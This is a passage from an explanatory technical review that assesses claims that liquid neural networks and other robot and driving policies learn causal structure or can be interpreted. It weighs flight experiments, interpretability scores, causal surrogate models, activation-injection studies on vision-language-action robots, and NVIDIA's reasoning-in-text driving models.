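The neurons follow an equation that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced for predicting time series. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I, t, \theta)\right] \odot x + f(x, I, t, \theta) \odot A$$

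Here x is the list of neuron states, I the input, τ a fixed time constant for each neuron, A a list of learned offsets and θ the weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and f is a small neural layer that squashes a weighted sum of states and inputs into a fixed range.

In an older continuous-time network, the state of a neuron decays at the fixed rate 1/τ. In a liquid network, it decays at the rate 1/τ + f, where f depends on the input and changes how fast the neuron responds. If τ is ten seconds, the neuron's effective time constant is ten seconds when f is 0 and one second when f is 0.9. The word "liquid" refers to this variable time constant.

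A computer has to solve the equation numerically, in many small steps. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network or CfC, replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution:

$$x(t) = \sigma(-f\,t) \odot g + [1 - \sigma(-f\,t)] \odot h$$

The functions g and h are two more neural layers, and σ outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each goes into the mixture. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), the CfC matches the accuracy of the original with much less computation.

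### What the 2021 proof establishes

Vorbach and colleagues base the causal claim on a resemblance. In 2003, Karl Friston and others introduced the dynamic causal model, which neuroscientists use to estimate how brain regions influence one another. Its simplest form is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (A + I \cdot B)\,x + C \cdot I$$

where x is the activity of the regions and I is an input such as a flashing light. A (not the offsets above) holds the fixed influences between regions, B describes how the input alters those influences, and C is the input's direct effect on each region.

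Vorbach and colleagues prove that a liquid network is a dynamic causal model if the output of f cannot jump when its inputs change slightly. The first step of the proof uses the Picard–Lindelöf theorem to show that the network's differential equation has exactly one solution from any starting state. The present state therefore determines the near future, and they count this as a causal structure.

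The second step finds the counterparts of B and C. With f = tanh(W_r x + W I + b), differentiating the right-hand side of the equation gives

$$C = W(1 - f^2) \odot A, \qquad B = W(f^2 - 1) \odot \left[2 W_r f \odot (A - x) + 1\right]$$

C represents what Vorbach and colleagues call external interventions, and B represents what they call internal interventions. They contrast this model with a plain neural differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), which has no input term and so cannot respond to changes in its surroundings.

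The algebra is correct, but it describes how the network responds to its own inputs. In neuroscience, x stands for regions of a real brain, so the values of B and C are hypotheses about that brain and may be false. An investigator who leaves out a region that drives two others can fit the same equation and find a connection between those two that does not exist. In a drone, x is the network's own memory, and anyone can calculate B and C from the weights. The proof therefore applies to the policy's own causal structure, which every network has, and does not cover the target, the trees or the demonstrator's reasons for turning.

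A liquid network that brakes for the dashboard light shows the gap. Take one neuron with the light L as its only input (0 for off, 1 for on), and let the car brake whenever x is above 0.25:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -[1 + \tanh(3L)]\,x + \tanh(3L)$$

With the light on, x rises towards 0.5 and the car brakes. With the light off, x decays to zero. The car never brakes for a pedestrian, yet the equation meets both conditions of the proof because it has a unique solution and, with the light off, its coefficients are C = 3 and B = −3.

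The proof also fails to distinguish liquid networks from competing networks. An older continuous-time network with an input, dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(W_r x + W I + b), also has a unique solution, and differentiating the equation gives non-zero values for both coefficients. An LSTM works in discrete steps, but its last state and its input uniquely determine its next state. Its gates also multiply the memory by a quantity that depends on the input, which is the role of B. The plain differential equation that fails the test has no input, whereas every network that Vorbach and colleagues flew received features from a camera.

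Vorbach and colleagues grant that an LSTM's gates could count as implicit interventions on the state, but say they cannot prove it because no direct relation links LSTMs to dynamic causal models. That leaves the question open, yet elsewhere in the paper they state flatly that LSTMs are not causal models. They also argue from their flights, in which gating did not seem to help.

They also argue that training a liquid network yields a causal model. Because the network's differential equation has a unique solution, a solver can trace it backwards and compute how each weight contributed to the error. They conclude that interventions during training help the network learn the causal mapping. But those "interventions" are only the frames of a fixed recording, so a liquid network can learn a shortcut from them just as an LSTM can.

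In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) stated a version of the claim that does concern the surroundings. In their diagram, the task determines where the robot goes, and the robot's position determines what the camera records. A policy should therefore meet two conditions. It should not fly forwards merely because the images show forward motion, which is the copying habit again, and it should respond to the target rather than to other things in view. They report that extra training images let nearly all their networks meet the first condition, but that many failed the second. Experiments are needed to determine whether a liquid network meets the second condition.

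### Simulated flights

Vorbach and colleagues ran their tests in AirSim, Microsoft's drone simulator. A program planned paths through the unoccupied space in the scene, and the networks learned to reproduce its commands from camera images. In the simplest task, the drone had to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away. In the others, it chased a moving target or "hiked" along a series of markers. Training took place only in clear weather.

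The liquid network was an NCP. The alternatives were two other continuous-time recurrent networks (ODE-RNN and CT-GRU), an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) with no memory. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of 50 for selected conditions.

| Network | Cube, clear | Cube, heavy rain | Cube, partly hidden | Chase, clear | Chase, heavy rain | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
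| NCP | 48 | 60 | 32 | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| CT-GRU | 40 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| CNN | 36 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 28 | 0 |
| LSTM | 24 | 4 | 20 | 66 | 44 | 2 |
| ODE-RNN | 18 | 2 | 24 | 52 | 44 | 4 |

In clear weather, the NCP reached the cube 24 times and the CT-GRU 20 times. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.55, so two equally good networks would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in the CT-GRU's favour to 27 in the NCP's. The NCP's leads over the LSTM (p ≈ 0.02) and the ODE-RNN (p ≈ 0.003) are more reliable, but its lead over the memoryless CNN could be chance (p ≈ 0.3). None of these figures is corrected for the number of comparisons.

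The NCP also did better in heavy rain than in clear weather, although Vorbach and colleagues write that heavy rain lowered every model's performance. A difference this small could easily arise by chance in 50 runs. Zewe's example of the NCP's superiority is chasing a moving object through a rainstorm, where it succeeded 27 times, against 22 each for the LSTM and the ODE-RNN. That is also not a reliable difference. In two conditions outside the table, the NCP came second, to the LSTM at chasing in fog (52% to 62%) and to the CT-GRU at reaching the cube in light rain (52% to 60%).

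Two results do clearly favour the NCP. It reached the cube in heavy rain almost twice as often as the next-best network (p ≈ 0.01), and it completed 15 hikes, while no other network completed more than two. Fit to the recordings was again a poor guide to closed-loop performance. In the forest version of the hike, the ODE-RNN matched the demonstrator's recorded commands much better than the NCP did, scoring −0.896 to the NCP's −0.676 on a scale where −1 is perfect. However, the ODE-RNN completed only 4% of hikes.

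Vorbach and colleagues conclude that only the NCP captured the causal structure of the tasks. Their evidence includes saliency maps that highlight the cube for the NCP but not for the other networks. Researchers dispute whether such maps show what a network uses, and the flight results cast doubt on the conclusion. The target moved along a random path, so a drone could not follow it without responding to its position. The LSTM followed it in 33 of 50 runs, so its commands must have depended on the target, though less reliably than the NCP's.

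The flights did not include a test like Déletang and colleagues' maze experiment, which changed single features of the scene. Bad weather alters the whole image, so a network could fail in it either because it relied on the wrong feature or because the right one was no longer visible.

### Outdoor flights

Chahine and colleagues moved the experiment to a real quadrotor. They trained the networks on recordings of a human pilot flying it towards five targets in a wood, in summer, autumn and winter. They varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, and made artificial approach sequences by cropping single images more and more tightly around the target. These sequences increased the training set more than 2.5 times.

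In the main test, the drone started about ten metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone stayed within two metres of the chair and kept it centred in the picture for ten seconds. Each network flew the drone 40 times at each of four sites: the training wood, another part of the wood, a lawn on the MIT campus, and a brick patio where the researchers placed other chairs, some red, as distractions. The table gives the percentage of successful flights. The GRU-ODE is another continuous-time network, and the TCN processes a fixed window of past frames.

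| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Urban lawn | Urban patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| TCN | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CfC succeeded more often than the LSTM on both the lawn (36 successes against 25, p ≈ 0.01) and the patio (27 against 11, p ≈ 0.001), and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The NCP beat the LSTM by a smaller margin on the patio (p ≈ 0.04) and did slightly worse than it on the lawn.

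The NCP's result on the lawn does not fit the causal explanation well. The 2021 proof concerns the differential equation that the NCP uses. The CfC only approximates a solution to that equation, using gates, which Vorbach and colleagues had suggested did not help with causality. If the property they proved made a policy robust, the NCP should have beaten the LSTM on the lawn as well. Instead, the NCP and the LSTM differed there by five points, while the two liquid networks differed by 32.5. Chahine and colleagues call both liquid networks causal and cite the 2021 paper as support.

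The networks differed even more when the drone started further away in the training wood. From 10 metres, the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM succeeded in all ten flights. From 20 metres, the CfC succeeded nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the others never. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once. Ten flights per distance are enough to establish the CfC's advantage over the LSTM at 20 metres, but there were too few successes at 30 metres to rank the networks. The chair stood in shade and looked small from that far away, so the test probably measured how well a network picks out a faint target more than whether it had learned which object to fly to.

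Changes to the chair itself are more informative about causes. When Chahine and colleagues turned the chair on its side on the lawn, the LSTM's success rate halved, while the CfC's fell by only about a tenth. When they hid half of the chair behind a black curtain, the CfC's rate fell by about 30% and the LSTM's by about 60%, but the NCP and the ODE-RNN did as well as before. The ODE-RNN had already done poorly on the lawn, so its success rate had little room to fall.

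In another test, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn among distractions. The CfC completed 70% of its runs (14 of 20) and the LSTM completed 30%. The networks had learned only to approach a single chair. A hand-written rule sent the drone up 1.6 metres whenever the bright patch in the saliency map grew large enough, so that the next chair came into view.

The outdoor results are good evidence that a small CfC can fly to a familiar object in unfamiliar places more reliably than the five alternatives tested. They are also indirect evidence about causes, since a policy that steered by tree trunks would probably have failed on a brick patio, and one that flew to anything red would have gone to the wrong chair. But the same argument applies to every network to the extent that it succeeded, and even the LSTM reached the right chair on 25 of 40 flights on the lawn.

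The CfC's lead could have other explanations. Both liquid networks had sparse, worm-like wiring, and the comparison includes neither an LSTM with that wiring nor a liquid network without it, so it cannot separate the effect of the equation from that of the wiring. Chahine and colleagues also selected one final model per architecture by its error on the recorded data. Forty flights with one trained network show how reliably that network flies, but another training run of the same architecture might have produced a network that flies better or worse.

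Their saliency maps weaken the 2021 argument. With the extra training images, all the networks' maps highlighted the target. In some flights, the LSTM's map showed the chair clearly while the drone flew away from it. Chahine and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the image layers and the recurrent part that follows them. The maps come from the image layers alone, so they cannot show how the recurrent part uses their output.

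### Measuring whether the neurons are readable

Hasani's claim covers readability as well as causes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried to measure readability directly in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. Hasani and Rus are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The paper starts from the idea that a neuron is easy to interpret if it responds to one recognisable situation and no other neuron responds to that situation.

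Wang and colleagues extract a list of the situations that a trained policy distinguishes, since no such list exists. They run the policy and record the state of the world and each neuron's response. For each neuron, they then fit a decision tree that predicts its response from the state. Each path through the tree is a short rule, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging clockwise", and they treat these rules as the policy's behaviours. Since the true state may be unavailable when a robot is in use, they also train a classifier to infer the rule from the neuron's response.

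Three scores follow from this. The first is the variance of a neuron's response while one rule holds, which should be low. The second, modularity, is high if each neuron is informative about one rule and uninformative about the rest. The third, the mutual information gap, compares the neuron that is most informative about a rule with the runner-up. Leaving out a correction for rules that overlap, it is

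$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I[z^{i^*}; P_k] - \max_{j \neq i^*} I[z^{j}; P_k]}{H[P_k]}$$

where P_k is one of K rules, z^j is the response of neuron j, i* is the most informative neuron, I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) and H is entropy, which puts the rules on a common scale. A large gap means that a person can look at one neuron to find out whether the rule applies.

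Wang and colleagues compared six small architectures on balancing a pendulum, making the simulated HalfCheetah robot run, and steering a car from camera images in a simulator. They checked their scores against measures of rule size that earlier research had linked to how quickly people respond to an explanation and how satisfied they are with it. One measure counts the new concepts a reader has to take in. The table gives the gap (higher is better) and the number of concepts (lower is better) for the two harder tasks. FC is a plain network without memory, and GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

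| Network | Gap, running | Concepts, running | Gap, driving | Concepts, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.216 | 2.72 | 0.390 | 1.88 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 4.16 | 0.159 | 2.75 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 3.94 | 0.161 | 1.75 |
| FC | 0.182 | 4.02 | 0.135 | 2.88 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 4.20 | 0.139 | 3.00 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 3.92 | 0.195 | 2.38 |

The NCP has the largest gap in both tasks, and Wang and colleagues report that it also did best on the pendulum. In the running task, one of its neurons followed the phases of the robot's gait. Another was most active when the robot was about to trip, so an engineer could use that neuron's activity as a warning signal. In driving, the GRU had slightly fewer and shorter rules than the NCP, even though the GRU's gap was much smaller.

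The CfC ranks near the bottom, needing the most concepts in both tasks and having the second-lowest gap in each, yet it was the liquid network that flew best outdoors. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but interpretability and flight performance, which the original claim links, do not seem to come from the same source. The NCP would be the better choice for readable neurons on these figures, and the CfC for flying a drone to an outdoor target.

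It is uncertain how well the scores measure readability. The gap agreed with the rule-size measures better than the other two scores did, with rank correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on the pendulum and in running and 0.66 to 0.77 in driving, but nobody asked people to read the rules or use them to predict what a robot would do. Wang and colleagues examined only the NCP's layer of "command" neurons, but the whole recurrent state of the LSTM, the GRU and the CfC. They acknowledge that their rules describe single moments rather than sequences and depend on a set of state variables chosen by people. If a neuron in the driving network had responded to bushes, a decision tree limited to the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre would still have described the neuron in those terms.

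The scores are also only correlations, since Wang and colleagues did not alter any neuron's response to see whether the robot's action changed. This experiment would be easy with so few neurons, and it would test Hasani's statement about the role of every cell much more directly.

### Later versions

Several variants of the liquid equation have since appeared. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), which compares liquid networks with ordinary recurrent ones, lists Liquid-S4, which combines the liquid approach with another family of sequence models, and a version with more biologically detailed neurons. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* gives an exact closed-form solution to the original equation, which could allow a cleaner test of whether the CfC's advantage comes from the equation or from the CfC's approximation of its solution.

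Robotics researchers have also adopted the causal description. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation* (2026) lists continuous-time networks among the architectures into which earlier researchers built causal representations, and notes that most such work was tested in simulation. Chahine and colleagues' flights are an exception, but their sites were all within reach of one campus and the drone nearly always flew to the same kind of chair.

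The largest descendants of the worm-inspired networks are the Liquid Foundation Models, a family of liquid-inspired designs with between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, according to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*. Plotting each neuron in turn made the 19-neuron controller seem transparent, but it is not a practical way to interpret networks this large.

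## Fitting a causal model to a policy that is already trained

Changing how a policy is built or trained can make it perform worse. For example, compressing Atari screens into candidate causes lowered every policy's reward, and CCW-Net gave better explanations in the racing game but had a much larger action error. An engineer can avoid this loss of performance by leaving the policy alone and fitting a separate causal model to its behaviour. The policy then drives exactly as before, and the engineer uses the causal model only to answer questions about it. This also works for a policy whose weights the engineer cannot see.

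Questions about a policy's behavior are of two kinds, "Why did you do that?" and "Why didn't you do this instead?" *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in robots, cites several studies in which people's questions about plans were mostly of the second kind. To answer the second kind, the engineer needs to know what would have happened if the policy had acted differently, which a log of its actions does not contain.

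### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposed the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, instead of the single equation it would have in an ordinary structural causal model. The equation for the effect of action A on variable X is written $F_{X.A}$.

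The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army. The agent has four actions, and the model has nine state variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks. The arrow from workers to supply depots is labeled with the action "build supply depot", because workers add to the number of depots only when the agent takes that action. Variables with no outgoing arrows, such as the number of destroyed units, represent the rewards.

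Producing an explanation takes three steps:

1. A person draws the graph. Madumal and colleagues consider this much easier than modelling the whole environment.
2. A regression method fits the equations while the agent trains. Each stored experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and it updates only the equations for that action.
3. To explain an action, a program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports the first and last links of this chain and leaves out the middle, so as not to overwhelm the reader. For a "why not" question, it also works out the chain for the alternative and reports only the values that differ.

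In the StarCraft example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The program compares the actual number of depots (one) with an optimal number (three) and outputs the explanation that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This does not quite follow from the paper's formal definition. That definition is based on simulating the alternative action, and building barracks would not change the number of depots.

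### Why the car did not change lanes

An invented driving case shows how the formal definition works. A policy is driving a car at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a van travelling at 12. In the left lane, another car is 15 metres behind the policy's car and travelling at 26. The policy brakes, and a passenger asks why it did not change lanes.

The engineer's graph has an arrow from each action to the clearance C, meaning the distance to the nearest vehicle in the chosen lane two seconds later, and an arrow from C to the reward for avoiding collisions. Suppose that regression on driving logs has produced these two equations:

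$$F_{C.\text{brake}} = g + 2(v_{\text{van}} - v) + 6, \qquad F_{C.\text{change}} = r - 2(v_{\text{rear}} - v)$$

Here g is the gap to the van, r the gap to the car behind in the left lane, and v the car's own speed. The extra 6 metres is how much less the car travels if it brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds. Braking leaves 40 − 16 + 6 = 30 metres, and changing lanes would leave 15 − 12 = 3. The answer is that the car braked to avoid a collision, because braking leaves 30 metres of clearance instead of 3.

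This is correct about the traffic, but neither equation contains the policy. The program infers a reason from the traffic by assuming that the policy does whatever serves its reward. The passenger would get the same answer even if the policy had never learned to change lanes. The error would appear only in a different situation. If the other car were 150 metres behind, changing lanes would leave 138 metres, so the model would predict a lane change, but the policy would still brake. An explanation of this kind therefore needs, at a minimum, a check of how often the model correctly predicts what the policy does.

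Madumal and colleagues ran this check on six tasks. Their program uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, finds the variable that would change most, and predicts the action attached to that equation. With the best of three regression methods, it predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II, 86.0% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 74.2% in Taxi, 72.1% in LunarLander, 69.7% in MountainCar and 56.9% in BipedalWalker. These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action. CartPole has only two actions, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The model did worst on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that is the closest of the six tasks to real robotics, and Madumal and colleagues say the model cannot handle continuous actions accurately.

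A causal model can also predict the environment very well and still be little help in understanding the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fitted causal model predicts the environment's dynamics almost perfectly and gives explanations that are 82% more stable. Neither result would show whether a policy brakes because it cannot change lanes.

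### Learning the graph from recorded behaviour

If a person draws the causal graph and leaves out an arrow, explanations based on the graph cannot include that influence. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) instead learns the arrows from recordings of the trained agent. People still choose the variables. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the variables are the numbers of units of each type on each side.

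For each pair of variables j and i, the method fits a model f that predicts the next change in i from the current value of j and the other variables. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, known as BART. The method then estimates the effect of j on i as

$$\tau_{ji} = f(\kappa_j = 1,\ \text{rest}) - f(\kappa_j = 0,\ \text{rest})$$

where κ_j is the standardised value of variable j, so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The graph gets an arrow from j to i if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. A global graph summarises all the recorded games, and a local one gives the strength of each arrow in a single game state.

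These arrows represent causes only if the variables include every common cause, as Zhang and colleagues assume they do. They added elapsed time as a variable because two types of unit that tend to appear at the same stage of a game could otherwise seem to affect each other.

To test predictions, Zhang and colleagues included the agent's action as a variable and predicted it from the variables with arrows into it. The table shows the percentage of actions predicted correctly.

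| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL beats a single decision tree on three of the four tasks, but the graph may not be the reason. Its predictors are sums of many trees, which usually predict better than one tree. They also receive variables that are not causes in the graph. A sum of trees with no graph would have been a fairer comparison. The test also left out every moment when the local graph had no arrow into the action.

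Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the recorded runs and do not recover the network's own computation. In the dashboard light example, if the light and the pedestrian nearly always appear together in the log, a method like this could draw its arrow to braking from either one and predict the braking well, regardless of which one the policy uses.

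### Giving the agent tests

An investigator who can run the agent is not limited to the data in its log. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A model fitted to the robot's log might include the rule that it can deliver only blue crates.

Their program tests the agent by giving it short plans to carry out in a simulator. It starts with a list of the agent's actions and a list of properties that the user understands, such as where a truck is or whether a location is blue. It varies the starting state to find what each action requires, and has the agent carry out actions to find what they change. To check whether colour matters, it can have the robot try to deliver a crate that isn't blue. The program produces a readable list of preconditions and effects. Because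 this list comes from interventions, it is better evidence about causes than a graph fitted to a log.

Verma and Srivastava show that such tests are enough to derive a causal model efficiently if the setting is deterministic, fully observable and unchanging, but traffic is none of these. Their model also does not predict a policy's choices. A user can learn from it whether the robot can deliver a crate and what will happen if it does, but not whether the robot will decide to deliver it. For the same reason, a passenger could not use even a perfect model of this kind to find out why the car braked.

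### Simulating other futures in traffic

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that requires a simulator that can continue a traffic scene in many plausible ways, but no causal graph. In the paper's main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of an autonomous car and slows down, the autonomous car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why.

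CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 futures in which the other vehicles may pursue different goals. The car changes lanes in some of these futures and not in others. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average rewards in the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no lane change}]$$

The reward r has several components, including travel time, collisions and acceleration, and travel time differs most. To find causes in the traffic, CEMA fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' actions, then ranks those actions by their regression weights. The passenger learns that changing lanes shortens the trip and, after asking why, that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. A passenger can also ask a "what if" question, such as what would happen in a merging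 scene if a vehicle that had stopped to let the car in went straight on instead. CEMA's answer is that the car would slow down and give way.

The ranking of causes in the traffic depends on correlation across the simulated futures. Drawing the other vehicles' goals at random makes the method much like an experiment, but actions that serve the same goal still occur together. When a vehicle is about to turn right, it brakes and becomes slower than the car behind it, so the regression could identify either as the cause.

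Gyevnar and colleagues compared the causes CEMA identified with expert explanations, rather than scoring its predictions of the car's actions. The two agreed in all four scenarios. When the researchers increased the traffic in one scenario to 20 vehicles, described by 180 features, CEMA still identified the most important causes. However, the experts had developed IGP2, the planner that drove the car, and two of them also co-wrote the CEMA paper. IGP2 searches over named manoeuvres such as lane changes and turns, so it is much easier to explain than a network that turns images into steering. Gyevnar and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement-learning policy could also generate CEMA's simulated futures. The explanation would then come from running the policy itself, though a policy that steers by camera would need realistic images of every simulated future.

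The answer to a "why not" question can also lie in the policy's training. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a car in the CARLA simulator with a table that gives a value to each action in each situation. To explain why the car preferred one action to another, they replayed the training log, leaving out either some of its bad experiences, such as driving off the road, or the penalties for them. They looked for the smallest group of experiences for which this changed the decision. In 46 of 47 decisions, the car switched to the alternative they had asked about, and the median group contained one experience. In one case, the car braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight on because, in training episode 435, going straight had taken it off the road.

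This answer comes directly from the learning process, without a fitted graph. Replaying the log is exact only because the policy is a table over seven coarse features. The replay also keeps the rest of the log fixed, so it cannot show what else the car would have tried without the bad experience.

### Why a grasp or a stack failed

When a robot drops a cube, an engineer usually wants to know why the action failed before asking why the robot chose it. Marfil and colleagues describe a method for explaining such failures that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro proposed in 2022. The method learns a causal Bayesian network from simulated runs of a task. After a failure, it finds the closest state in which the robot would have succeeded and explains the failure by the difference between the two states. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro applied a network learned in simulation to several real robots with different bodies.

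Suppose a robot releases a cube 2.5 centimetres off centre and 2 centimetres above the stack, and the cube falls. The network might give that release a 20% chance of success, compared with 25% for a release 1 centimetre lower and 85% for one 1 centimetre closer to the centre. The explanation would be that the cube fell because the robot released it too far to one side. For a failed grasp, the variables might be the gripper's position and opening. The network models what happens to the cube, so an engineer who wants to know why a learned policy released it off centre has to examine the policy.

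Marfil and colleagues find that most work on robot explanation concerns plans. A planner stores what each action requires and changes, so a robot can explain that it is approaching a trolley because it must be close to pick it up. Krarup and others explain why a robot did one thing instead of another by putting the alternative into the plan, planning again and comparing the results. Marfil and colleagues find far fewer proposals for explaining actions that the robot did not take, and only three of the nine typical approaches they list handle counterfactual questions.

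Of these nine, only a method by Gjærum and others is for black-box controllers. It fits a decision tree with a linear function in each leaf to the controller and uses the tree to find a different state for comparison. It then runs the real controller on that state, so the action it reports is the controller's own, though the tree may choose an unhelpful state. The review appeared in 2026 but counts publications only up to January 2024, before the experiments on large robot models described below.

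### Changing a robot policy's internal activations

An investigator with access to a network can intervene on its activations, the numbers its layers compute, and observe how the robot's movement changes. This experiment uses the policy itself, so it does not need a surrogate. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands.

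Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, activated small groups of neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow". This changed the height and speed of a robot arm's movements in simulation. They also tested the method on a real arm. Such interventions usually keep the same strength throughout a movement. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses a controller to adjust the strength as the robot moves.

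Changing a robot's speed doesn't reveal whether it reaches for an object or for the place where the object stood in training. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to separate these possibilities. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then gave it task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations at every time step t:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

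H stands for the activations in layer ℓ. If they represent an object to find, the arm should look for that object in the new scene. If they represent a path, the arm should repeat the movement from task A.

For tests in simulation, the table gives the share of cases, excluding near-ties, in which the arm's commands were closer to those of task A, and the success rate on task B.

| Model | Closer to task A | Success on task B |
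|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 comes from 1,968 episodes and hardly depends on the ties, which made up 0.3% of time steps, compared with 60% for X-VLA. The GR00T figure falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when Grant and colleagues compare the velocity of the arm's tip instead of the commands. Random changes of the same size had only a chance-level effect, so the content of the injected activations matters.

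Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected activations from the stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs in which the instruction was about the toy. When they injected activations from the toy task during stacking instructions, it followed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs. Without injection, it never switched tasks in 49 runs, and with random changes it did so once in 48. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed on empty air or another block.

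Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why such policies fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its results make it appear. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer module that produces π0.5's movements. Even a policy that locates objects correctly must convert their positions into coordinates before it moves, and π0.5 may have done so by those layers. Without the overwriting, the real arm went to the displaced object. More direct evidence comes from a benchmark they cite, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes in object position.

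They also changed the instructions. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 runs. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene largely shows what to do, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it does not. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of every language-capable model with over 99% accuracy, so an auditor who relied on it could easily conclude that the policy was following its instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which intervenes on the action modules of two VLAs, likewise finds that sensitivity to changed instructions depends on the model.

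Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features for 79 concepts related to handling objects. In 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, switching off a single feature had no effect on the robot's success. They suggest that several features carry the same concept, so if switching off one "grasp" feature changes nothing, the policy may still use the concept of grasping.

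## Driving models that state their causes in words

Some vision-language-action (VLA) driving models use camera images to write out the cause of a manoeuvre, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing, and then plan the vehicle's path. An engineer, a passenger or a regulator can read this text without knowing anything about neural networks, whereas changing a network's activations takes expertise and access to its weights.

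The chip company NVIDIA has made the most detailed case for this design. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that policies trained by imitation are brittle in rare, dangerous situations because recordings contain few examples of them. A model that reasons in text could consider alternative outcomes before it acts, and a monitor could check the text while the car is moving. Training could also reward the text as well as the path. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) likewise presents reasoning about cause and effect as the way to handle situations outside a model's training. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that a larger version provides the interpretability needed for safety validation and for work with regulators. The text must give the policy's real reason to provide that interpretability, although reasoning in text could improve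 the driving even if it does not.

### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Alpamayo-R1 handles its inputs and outputs as one sequence:

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau]$$

The first two items are recent camera images and the car's recent motion. Reason is the text, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, and τ is the planned path. Each item can depend on all the earlier ones. In the published tests, the model received two seconds of history from two front cameras.

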